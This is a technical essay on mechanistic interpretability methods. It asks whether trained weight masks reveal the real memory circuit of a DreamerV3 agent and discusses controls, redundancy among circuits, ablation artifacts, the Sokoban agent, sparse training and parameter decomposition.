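A reward-shuffled agent addresses this. It trains in the same environment for just as long, but a coin flip in each episode decides which object earns the reward. The agent can still learn to recognise objects and walk to the fork, but the cue no longer helps, and the best expected return is 0.41. DreamerV3's world model might still keep the cue to predict what the agent would see if it walked back, so one should check with a probe that the recurrent state doesn't hold the cue at the fork.

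One then trains a mask on this agent for the original matching task. If the masked agent earns 0.80, the procedure can build a memory from general navigation skills. If the masked agent stays at 0.41 while the normal agent earns 0.80 with a mask of the same size, the circuit very likely depends on something the normal agent learned from the matching reward.

The normal agent can also serve as its own control if the mask is trained on a task the agent can't do. Suppose the object in the first room is red or blue, and its colour never mattered during training. The new task is to turn left at the fork after a red object and right after a blue one. If the normal agent's recurrent state doesn't retain the colour, but a mask of the same size makes the agent succeed, deletions can create a memory the agent never had. Asking the agent to go to the object that doesn't match would be a weaker control,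 since a mask could reuse the agent's existing memory.

Finally, the tests on new layouts should include some where different mechanisms would lead to different actions, such as layouts where a detail near the fork is no longer correlated with the cue. The masked agent should also fail where the intact agent fails.

Equal failure rates don't show that the two agents share a mechanism. Suppose both fail in 30% of very long hallways. If their failures are unrelated, they will fail together in only about 9%, whereas agents with the same mechanism should fail together in close to 30%. Some hallways may be hard for any agent, so evidence of a shared mechanism also requires more overlap than two separately trained agents would show.

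## Whether there is one circuit or many

A network can contain more than one subnetwork that does the same task, and the sparsity penalty favors keeping just one. A mask may therefore isolate a computation the agent really performs and still miss others. Training the same mask twice shows whether the procedure is repeatable, but not whether a different mask would work equally well or whether a separately trained agent has a matching circuit.

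### Training the same mask twice

Mask training is partly random because the masks are sampled and the choice and order of examples vary. To measure this, Csordás and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, picked ten random pairs of image classes for each network, and trained two separate masks on each pair. They used two-class tasks to make the masks as sparse as possible, since sparser masks might be less stable. Over the 100 pairs of masks, the mean intersection over union (IoU) was 93.26%, with a spread of 0.96 percentage points. Two masks of equal size with that IoU share 96.5% of their weights.

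Csordás and colleagues point out that even a perfect method would score below 100% if the network contains redundant weights. Suppose a task needs 1,000 weights, and 70 of them could each be replaced by one other weight. If each mask keeps one of the two at random, two masks will keep the same one in about 35 cases. The masks then share 965 of the 1,035 weights that appear in at least one of them, for an IoU of 93.2%. A little redundancy could therefore account for the measured figure's entire shortfall from 100%.

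Redundancy could also exist on a larger scale, between whole routes. If two routes were equally good and each mask kept one at random, the IoU would be close to one for some pairs of masks and close to zero for others. A single pair without any overlap would have raised the standard deviation over the 100 pairs to about 9 points, so apparently every pair overlapped. A second route may still exist, because mask training could select the same one every time, for instance if its weights are slightly larger.

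The IoU also depends on the density of the masks, which Csordás and colleagues don't report for this test. Two random masks have an expected IoU of 5% if they each keep 10% of the weights, but 82% if they each keep 90%. At 90%, an IoU of 93.26% would also mean that only about half of the weights deleted by either mask are deleted by both. The networks were also trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so encourages redundancy.

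It is hard to predict from this how stable a mask that keeps 0.16% of DreamerV3's parameters would be. Two random masks of that size would have almost no overlap, so even an IoU of 0.5 would show that the procedure consistently selects certain weights. But the network has more than 600 parameters for each one the mask keeps, so many other weights could serve as substitutes.

Circuit searches in language models can be much less repeatable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports a mean IoU of 0.561 between circuits found on resampled sets of prompts, and less stability in larger models. Some of this variation comes from the search method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a way of scoring edges that made circuits at least as repeatable as those from an established method, at similar faithfulness.

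How researchers define the task also affects which circuit they find. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task and finds that a circuit for one variant often fails on another. In one task whose variants differed only in position, circuits for neighbouring positions had an IoU of 0.60 to 0.76, but those for the first and last positions had an IoU of only 0.41. A memory agent might likewise use partly different weights in short and long hallways. Two masks trained on different mixtures of hallways could then differ even though each is accurate for its own episodes.

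### Deleting a circuit without losing the ability

The inverted masks for double addition give more direct evidence of redundancy. How well the feed-forward network did without the hidden weights for the first pair depended on what Csordás and colleagues did to its input and output layers:

| Input and output layers | Accuracy on first pair | Accuracy on second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Also without the first pair's weights | 20% | 94% |
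| Only the weights that a mask for both pairs keeps | 7% | 62% |
| Complete | about 90% | about 90% |

Csordás and colleagues take the last row as a sign that the network contains an ensemble of subnetworks, each able to do the task fairly well. They leave open why the ability disappears in the second row. The mask for both pairs may have cut the spare routes off from the inputs and outputs, leaving their hidden parts in place but unable to carry a signal.

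The hidden weights for the first pair look necessary in the second row but not in the third. The result of a necessity test therefore depends on what happens to the rest of the network, so a test of what is necessary in the intact network should leave everything outside the proposed circuit in place.

This evidence also has an advantage over a second mask found by training, because a search can create the ability it is meant to find, as masks on random networks show. Here, no search had selected the remaining weights for their performance on the first pair. However, those weights were everything outside one mask, so the result doesn't show that the spare routes are small.

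For the memory agent, one could delete the circuit's weights from the recurrent layer and leave the encoder and actor intact. A return that stayed near 0.82 would mean the agent can remember the cue without this circuit. One could then train a second mask that can't use any of the circuit's weights, to see how small an alternative circuit can be.

### Families of minimal circuits

A circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A minimal circuit need not be the smallest one, because a completely different circuit may have fewer parts. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a server that goes down if its power supply fails or if both of its mirrored disks fail. Both are minimal causes, although the first involves one fault and the second involves two, and someone who wants to prevent outages has to know about both.

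The paper searches for families of minimal circuits in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 448 attention heads and 28 feed-forward blocks. To test a circuit, the researchers replace the signals of all other components with signals recorded on a different question. The circuit counts as sufficient if the KL divergence from the full model is at most a fifth of what it is when they replace every signal. On ten subjects from a multiple-choice exam, the search found about nine minimal circuits per subject. The paper shows three families in detail:

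| Circuits in the family | Median circuit size | Components in at least one circuit | Components in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

The circuits overlap much more than chance would predict. The 14 circuits in the first family together use 189 of the 476 components, while 14 random circuits of 55 components each would use about 390 and would almost never have a component common to all 14. But most of each circuit is replaceable. On average, a component used in the first family appears in only about four of its 14 circuits.

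These families may partly reflect the few questions used to find them, only 12 per subject. By the paper's measure, a circuit had to recover at least 80% of the full model's behaviour on those questions, but on new questions the circuits averaged only 38%. An older method that returns one circuit per subject did little better, at 42%.

The check for minimality is also imperfect because it removes one component at a time, which is enough only if adding components to a sufficient circuit never breaks it. When the researchers added random components to sufficient circuits, 83% of the enlarged circuits failed the sufficiency test. A circuit can therefore pass the minimality check and still contain a smaller sufficient one that can be reached only by removing several components at once. The researchers also pruned the enlarged circuits that had failed. When pruning led to a sufficient circuit,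 it was the original about half the time and a different one otherwise, so the circuit a search returns can depend on where the search starts.

All of this concerns heads and blocks in a language model, not single weights in an RL agent. Weight masks might vary even more. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of individual neurons were far less consistent within a task than circuits made of heads and blocks, and weights are even smaller units than neurons.

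### Why minimality doesn't single out a circuit

A small network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1, shows how several minimal circuits can coexist. Let the inputs $a$ and $b$ be 0 or 1, and let the output be

$$y = \tfrac12\max(0,a-b) + \tfrac12\max(0,b-a) + \tfrac12\max(0,a+b) - \max(0,a+b-1).$$

The network has four hidden units, one for each term, and each unit has three weights. Suppose that any output above 0.25 counts as "true", and that a mask can delete weights but not the constant in the last unit.

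| Network | Weights | Both inputs 0 | One input 1 | Both inputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First two units | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Last two units | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\tfrac12\max(0,a)+\tfrac12\max(0,b)-\max(0,a+b-1)$ | 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two units detect whether one input is larger than the other. The last two add the inputs and cancel the sum when both are 1. The circuit in the bottom row uses parts of the first, second and fourth units. All three circuits are minimal, since deleting any further weights gives a wrong answer for some input. A sparsity penalty favours six weights over seven, but it doesn't distinguish between the two circuits with six. The network still computes XOR when either one is removed, so neither is necessary, and neither is the whole mechanism because the intact network always adds their outputs.

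In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and modelling assumptions allow only one set of parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability likewise allow only one explanation of a given behaviour. If two incompatible explanations both fully meet those standards, meeting them can't be the reason to believe either.

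To test this, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it by removing everything outside that circuit, much as a weight mask does. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. This count includes circuits that contain smaller ones, so the number of minimal circuits is presumably lower. Even within a single circuit, there were on average 536 ways to interpret the hidden units as logic gates, all consistent with the circuit's activations.

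Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five units, the median number of combinations of circuit and interpretation rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one such combination. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, plausibly because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. If DreamerV3 only had to remember one object, it would have a lot of spare capacity and so might have many explanations.

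Méloux and colleagues doubt that a preference for sparse circuits can solve the problem. They ask whether one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and report that sparsity didn't single out an explanation in their experiments. They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring a causal justification for each part that an explanation leaves out. The second circuit in the XOR example would fail this standard because it leaves out the first two units, which affect the intact network's output.

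Their networks are tiny, but there is evidence of the same problem in larger ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two circuits with little overlap both preserve a transformer's accuracy if their contributions to the output differ by less than half the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. The theorem assumes that two such circuits exist, so it doesn't show how common they are.

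The same reasoning applies to an agent's choice of action, which does not change despite errors in the Q-values as long as the gap between the two highest Q-values is wide enough. More masks therefore preserve the agent's actions than match its Q-values.

However, a wide margin doesn't necessarily mean more circuits in practice. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

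### Redundancy as a property of the network

One reply is that redundancy is a property of the network, so finding several circuits is a valid result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with different structures implement the same function in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It compares this to degeneracy in biology, where different structures perform the same function. It also cites work on backup heads, which are attention heads that contribute more when researchers disable the heads that normally perform the task.

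This reply seems right for the XOR network, where a full explanation describes both routes and how they add up. It also fits the double-addition result. It is weaker for alternatives found only by search, because some may be overfitted to the examples or be artifacts of the mask. Each alternative therefore needs the same controls as the first circuit.

Whether a researcher needs to find all the circuits depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, several explanations can be acceptable if each helps to predict or control the model. One mask is enough to show that a few weights can do the task. But someone who wants to remove the agent's memory has to find every circuit that supports it, since the agent could keep using any that remain.

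Calling a subnetwork "the circuit" is misleading unless training other masks has failed to find alternatives. A better approach is to train many masks from different random starts and report the fraction that keep each weight. Weights that every mask keeps are the best candidates for parts the agent can't do without.

The core isn't itself a circuit, though. The weights shared by two different minimal circuits can't be sufficient on their own, because each circuit could then be reduced to them. In the XOR example, the two six-weight circuits share no weights, so the core is empty even though the network computes XOR.

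Keep frequencies can also hide which weights belong together. If half of the masks kept the first two units and half kept the last two, all 12 weights would have a frequency of 50%. Only the overlap between individual masks would show the two separate groups. That overlap is therefore worth reporting, as is whether the different subnetworks fail in the same episodes.

### Separately trained agents and the evidence from RL

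Separately trained agents are harder to compare because their hidden units are not in the same order, but one can still compare the sizes of their circuits. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) reports these sizes for supervised networks trained on parity, the task of determining whether an odd number of three relevant bits are 1. In five training runs, the sparse subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

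These sizes match two known ways of computing parity, and the paper speculates that the networks use variants of them. If so, separate runs can arrive at related but different solutions. A third way needs only four neurons, but training doesn't seem to find it, so a network doesn't necessarily learn the smallest circuit that could do a task. For memory agents, besides comparing circuit sizes, one could check whether the circuits store the cue at the same step and fail in the same long hallways.

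The two studies that train masks on RL agents provide little evidence on whether there is one circuit or many. Liu and colleagues masked one pretrained network per environment and don't report repeated masks for the same task. The closest substitute is to compare their masks for different tasks, and any two of these have an IoU of at least 0.96. But some overlap is expected, because the masks keep most of the network and those that started from the same random logits would tend to agree anyway.

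Training the mask several times with a stronger penalty could test the claim that the shared weights are mostly not redundant, because interchangeable weights would appear in some masks but not others. The abstract of *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* mentions "circuits" in the plural, but no repeated masks, alternative circuits or comparisons between separately trained agents. Repeating the masks and searching for alternative circuits would take little extra work, since both require only more mask training on an existing agent.

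## From a sufficient subnetwork to an explained mechanism

Suppose that repeated training always gives nearly the same mask, that the masked memory agent earns 0.80 on new layouts, and that masks on agents with random weights or shuffled rewards fail. The researcher now knows which weights can do the task, but not what they compute. The test also used a masked network, whose signals differ from those in the intact agent.

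### How deleted weights affect the ones that stay

Suppose a hidden unit receives a cue signal, which is 1 after a ball and 0 after a key, along with hundreds of other signals that always add up to 5. Its bias is −5, so in the intact agent it outputs $\max(0, \text{cue} + 5 - 5)$, which equals the cue. A mask that keeps only the cue weight removes the 5, but the bias usually isn't masked, so it stays. The unit then outputs $\max(0, \text{cue} - 5)$, which is zero after either object, so the cue weight appears useless even though it carries the cue in the intact agent.

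Suppose a second unit has no bias or background signals and holds a less reliable copy of the cue. Mask training that replaces background signals with zero would select this unit, even if the intact agent relies on the first one. Replacing those signals with their average would lead it to select the first unit instead.

| How often the unit identifies the cue | Intact agent | Background set to zero | Background set to its average |
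|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Second unit | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of change "context distortion" and test whether it makes researchers choose the wrong circuit in language models.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues started from ten reference circuits from InterpBench, a set of small models built to implement known computations, and four from published analyses of pretrained models. One of those four is for Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year. The researchers made alternative circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the components in a reference circuit with components from outside it. They compared only circuits of equal size, so that no circuit had an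 advantage from keeping more of the model.

The researchers gave each circuit a faithfulness score and a behaviour score. The faithfulness score was the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's on 100 prompts. The behaviour score was the percentage of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gave the full model's answer or, for Greater-Than, a late enough year. The researchers counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score had the worse behaviour score.

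They calculated faithfulness with three kinds of ablation, replacing the signals outside the circuit with zero, their average over many prompts, or signals recorded on another prompt (resampling). They always measured behaviour with resampling. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs for the pretrained models. The lower half compares circuits from four automated searches, again at equal size.

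| Circuits compared | Zero | Average | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, naming the recipient | 19.5% | 24.7% | 6.1% |
| Edited, Greater-Than | 53.4% | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| Edited, completing Python documentation | 18.6% | 12.7% | 5.6% |
| Edited, completing acronyms | 33.8% | 20.2% | 7.8% |
| Found by ACDC (Conmy and colleagues' algorithm) | 39.9% | 25.2% | 20.6% |
| Found by EAP (gradient estimates) | 44.1% | 23.1% | 15.9% |
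| Found by EAP-IG (refined gradient estimates) | 37.6% | 46.2% | 24.4% |
| Found by Edge-SP (trained edge mask) | 42.9% | 18.8% | 13.2% |

On Greater-Than, choosing between two circuits by their faithfulness under zero ablation was no better than chance. In misranked pairs, the preferred circuit's behaviour score was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other's. But when the task was to name the recipient, replacing signals with their averages caused more misrankings than zero ablation did.

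Under resampling, 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs of search results were misranked, but the average loss in those pairs was only 0.9 to 2.0 points. A single changed answer can shift the behaviour score by 0.33 points, so many of these pairs are near-ties that a different set of prompts might reverse. Under zero ablation, the average loss was 1.4 to 4.1 points for three of the searches and 11.75 points for Edge-SP. Edge-SP is also the closest of the four to a weight mask, since it trains its mask by gradient descent.

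To test whether the altered signals caused the misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that stayed misranked on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside them, trying up to 50 selections per pair. In 96 cases, some selection corrected the ranking on both sets. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined was enough, typically those leading into a single component.

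This is good evidence that the altered signals matter, though with 50 attempts per pair, some successes could be due to chance. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would be a useful control, because frequent reversals there would mean that restoration can push the score in either direction. The restored signals may also carry information that the circuit can't compute itself, so Geng and colleagues present restoration as a diagnosis, not as a new score.

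A more basic objection is that the behaviour score also comes from circuits running with resampled signals, so a circuit could count as "better" because it copes well with resampling. Sharing these conditions across both scores gives resampling an advantage in the table. Strictly speaking, the 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that matching the model's answers doesn't establish that a circuit is the mechanism.

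The InterpBench models partly answer this objection, because their computation is known in advance. In one of them, the edited circuit scored higher than the built-in one under zero ablation in 71.7% of comparisons, although those edited circuits' behaviour scores were 61 points lower on average. The behaviour score is less convincing for the Python documentation task, where the published circuit reproduces only 34% of the model's answers and the circuits from Edge-SP average 37%.

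### What this means for weight masks

Deleting a weight is a form of zero ablation, so weight masks use the method with the highest misranking rate in six of the eight rows above. An easy alternative is to give each unit the average of what it has lost:

$$b'_j = b_j + \sum_i (1 - m_{ij})\, w_{ij}\, \bar{x}_i .$$

Here $b_j$ is the bias of unit $j$, and $\bar{x}_i$ is the average signal from unit $i$ in the intact agent. In the example above, this restores the missing 5. The deleted weights still carry no information about the current episode, because the added term is constant. But a single average may fit poorly in a recurrent agent if the background signals at the fork differ from those in the hallway.

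A simple experiment would be to train several masks of equal size and rank them with and without this correction. If the ranking changes, the choice of circuit depends partly on how the researcher removes the other weights. Nobody seems to have tried this on an RL agent. Geng and colleagues studied edges and attention heads in transformers, and their rates may not carry over to single weights or to networks with a recurrent state.

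Masked agents can act without the original network, so their return can replace the resampled behaviour score. But return still measures how the altered network performs, so the mask with the highest return may not be the most faithful to the original.

Geng and colleagues could compare circuits with known references, but no such reference exists for DreamerV3's memory. The closest equivalent in RL is an agent whose mechanism researchers worked out without using a mask.

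### An agent with an explained mechanism

The Sokoban agent of Taufeeque and colleagues is one example. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The agent learned to play on 10-by-10 boards with four boxes. Its network has three recurrent layers that each run three times before every move. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, each a grid with one number per board square.

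The researchers inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels, which store planned moves. Short-term path channels hold moves for the near future, and long-term ones hold later moves. If one box will cross a square going right and another will later cross it going down, a long-term channel holds the later move until the first box has passed. The move then transfers to the short-term channel.

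The plan takes shape in several steps:

1. Weights from the input activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Plan-extension kernels, which are small grids of weights between path channels, lengthen each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase its last few moves, so that an alternative can grow.
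4. When two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested these claims separately. To test the path channels, they erased the values carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute them from the current observation, which kept the signals closer to normal than deleting the channels would have. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels. Erasing a random set of 37 path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference was not just because there were more path channels.

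The researchers also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time for box-movement channels and 99.7% for the channels that pass the next action to the output. It worked only 53.2% of the time for agent-movement channels, which the researchers attribute to steps where the agent is pushing a box and these channels have no effect.

Other tests targeted the algorithm. In a level with two equally good paths, removing the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels left both plans active, as expected if those kernels make the directions compete. Forcing the values at a wall to be positive stopped the backtracking, and the network planned a route through the wall.

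In the most demanding test, the researchers used their explanation to change what the agent could do. If the kernels build paths, stronger kernels should sustain longer paths. Multiplying the kernels by 1.4 enabled the network to solve a level of 40 by 40 squares. The original output layers only fit the training size, so the researchers used a small probe to read the actions from the hidden state. They also found the same kinds of kernels, and the same competition between directions, in four separately trained networks.

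| | Sokoban analysis | Weight mask |
|---|---|---|
| Parts identified | 59 path channels and the kernels between them | a list of kept weights |
| Meaning of a signal | "a box will move right from this square" | none |
| Role of the weights | extend, stop, erase or choose a path | kept or deleted |
| Timing | separate channels for near and later moves | one mask entry for all time steps |
| Prediction for a new case | stronger kernels allow longer paths | none without running the masked agent |
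| Sufficiency | these tests don't establish it | tested directly by return |
| Known gaps | 21 channels without a label | unclear, because no part has a stated role |

The researchers call their Sokoban account a partial reverse-engineering. Their tests show that the parts matter and function roughly as labeled, but not that these parts alone could play the game. A mask can show that the parts it keeps are enough to play, but not what they do. The two methods could be combined by training a mask on the Sokoban agent and checking whether it keeps the plan-extension kernels. If the masked agent reached the same solve rate without them, it would be playing in a different way.

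The memory agent needs the same kind of account. Suppose one recurrent unit holds the cue and keeps 99% of its value per step, and the actor needs at least half of the original value to choose correctly. The agent should then start to fail when the hallway takes about 69 steps, since $0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$. Doubling the weights that write the cue should add another 69 steps, provided the unit doesn't saturate. Even a mask that included all the weights involved wouldn't be enough to make either prediction.

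The Sokoban network was unusually easy to interpret because its channels are maps of the board. DreamerV3's recurrent units have no such layout, and hundreds of weights may feed each one. Researchers have tried to make such networks easier to interpret by training them with few weights from the start or by splitting an existing network's weights into more meaningful parts.

### Training with few weights from the start

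Gao and colleagues trained small language models that are sparse before pruning. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, and they kept fewer entries as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

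The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Deleting the circuits from the full models severely damaged performance, so the circuits were also necessary.

Some of these circuits are small enough to explain completely. In the circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The four components involved have only 41 connections to the whole network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

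Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model output one bracket instead of two. This happened in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake in the sparse model. Like the test with stronger kernels in Sokoban, these tests check the explanation in the whole network, on cases not used to find the circuit.

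The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and the researchers don't expect the approach to reach the most capable models. Reading a circuit took about a day of work, and they chose three that looked simple. An agent for a small grid world might be small enough to train this way. But the result would explain the sparse agent, and an existing DreamerV3 agent could store the cue differently.

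Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected them with "bridges" that translate each model's signals into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

### Doubts about the pruned circuits

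In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments on three language tasks. The sparse models again had smaller circuits, though the difference was less clear in one task. But several tests suggested that the circuits didn't show how the models worked.

One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but pruning still produced a circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn.

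Nodes also changed roles. One responded positively to male names in the full model, but negatively to female names in the pruned one. In another circuit, an attention head that attends back to the name in the full model attended equally to every word after pruning. The pruned model still worked because the remaining signals were strong only at names. An explanation based on the pruned circuit would leave out how the full model finds the name.

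The pruned subnetworks failed most clearly on new prompts. The task was to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged" with a pronoun for the first person named. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender worked just as well as matching the first person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the subnetworks from the 77 successful pruning runs gave it almost none, because they had kept only the rule based on the second person's gender.

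Part of the problem came from normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. If ten nodes each contribute a little to the right answer and pruning keeps two, the total signal shrinks, and the next normalisation layer amplifies what is left. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The same amplification could help masks on any agent with such layers, so it would be worth recording the intact agent's scales and reusing them in the masked agent.

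These results do not directly refute Gao and colleagues. Drori mostly used zero ablation, because it gave smaller circuits, and later wrote that average values might have been more faithful. The criticism also applies to the pruning, not to sparse training. Gao and colleagues call average ablation an imperfect test and say full confidence would require a stricter one.

In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suspects that such circuits depend on deletions whose effects cancel out. The researcher proposes removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the parts outside the circuit, instead of always removing all of them.

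### Decomposing the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Each part, or subcomponent, responds to one pattern of inputs, $V_c$, and produces one pattern of outputs, $U_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum of the subcomponents exact. A small extra network estimates which subcomponents matter for each input. Training aims to keep the number that matter small, while the output must stay the same when any combination of the others is partly or completely removed.

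The network that computes $x_1 + x_2 - x_2$ shows why "any combination" matters. With separate switches for its three paths, the output is

$$y = c\,x_1 + a\,x_2 - b\,x_2 .$$

When both inputs are 1, the wrong circuit ($a = 1$, $b = c = 0$) gives the right output, 1, but only because paths $b$ and $c$ are both off. Turning only $b$ back on changes the output to 0, and turning only $c$ back on changes it to 2.

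The correct circuit ($c = 1$, $a = b = 0$) fails this test too, because turning on $a$ gives 2. The two paths for $x_2$ cancel, but single weights can't represent them as a pair. Subcomponents can. Let one send $x_2$ equally to both hidden units, with strength $p$, and let another subtract one of these units from the other, with strength $q$. Then

$$y = x_1 + q\,(p\,x_2 - p\,x_2) = x_1$$

for every $p$ and $q$, so both can go in any combination, and only the path for $x_1$ matters.

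A masked agent can be checked in a similar way, by restoring random subsets of the deleted weights and measuring the return. The agent performs well with none or all of them restored. If it also performs well with only some restored, the mask probably doesn't depend on a special set of deletions. A drop is harder to interpret, since it could also come from restoring only one of a pair of weights that normally cancel.

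Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced an earlier version of the method that required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary that uses gradient ascent to find the most damaging removals. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 28 million parameters outside its word embeddings into about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 matter at each position in a text.

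The researchers then looked for the subcomponents behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched twice for a small set of subcomponents sufficient for this prediction, once by removing all the others and once with the adversary.

| Set of subcomponents | All others removed | Others partly removed at random | Others removed by the adversary |
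|---|---|---|---|
| 6, found without the adversary | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, found with the adversary | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Braun and colleagues conclude that the set of six is sufficient for the prediction but far from a full account of it. The set forms two readable pathways, one carrying the information that the princess is female and one detecting the verb, and it predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does. But it leaves out the computations that favour other words and those that suppress them. Random removals didn't reveal this omission, so the random check on a masked agent could miss a similar one.

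Removing everything outside a subnetwork can also hide what the full model needs. In a task about closing brackets, deleting certain attention subcomponents from the full model lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In a circuit of 158 subcomponents with all others removed, the same deletion left the probability near 1. In the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that such results cast doubt on most existing methods for finding subnetworks. This doubt applies to standard weight masks because they test a subnetwork only with every other weight removed.

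However, the decomposition doesn't fully pass its own test. Its KL divergence from the full model is 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80, and 25 after 160, at which point the output has nothing to do with the original. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, because a strong enough adversary can break even a faithful circuit by adding up small, meaningless effects. But there is no agreed point at which a failure stops counting as evidence against the circuit. Keeping only the subcomponents that matter for each input also reduces the model's performance to about what it was after 8% to 12% of its training.

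In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the method to replace single matrices in other language models. The standard version didn't reproduce the models closely enough for their comparison, so they used a modified one. They propose instead approximating each matrix by the product of two sparse ones. When they applied this to a matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters, it needed less than 1% of the data that the trained alternatives used. But they test circuits by setting all other units to their averages at once, so a good score could again depend on removals whose effects cancel out.

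### Decomposing only one behaviour

Explaining a single ability doesn't require decomposing the whole model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the parts of a model that handle chosen inputs. Running the ordinary method on those inputs alone isn't enough, because the subcomponents can then take arbitrary values for anything those inputs don't contain. Removing a subcomponent could therefore damage unrelated behaviour.

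They therefore train on two streams of data. On the target inputs, the adversary can remove the remainder $\Delta$, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary inputs, $\Delta$ stays fully active and can do the rest of the computation. The penalty on active subcomponents applies to both streams, which pushes mechanisms that aren't needed for the target into $\Delta$.

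When the target was CSS, the language for styling web pages, the method found 1,638 subcomponents in the model that Braun and colleagues had decomposed, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model with only these subcomponents produced outputs fairly close to the original's on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6) but much further from them on other languages (2 or more).

In a second experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for where a model with 85 million parameters stores the knowledge that Python programmers abbreviate "numpy" as "np" and "pandas" as "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one abbreviation erased that abbreviation and left the model's output on other text almost unchanged. They then swapped the output patterns within two pairs of subcomponents, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Training had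 not optimised for this swap, so its success is better evidence for the explanation than reproducing the original output. The researchers say this is an easy case because the model had memorised two short phrases.

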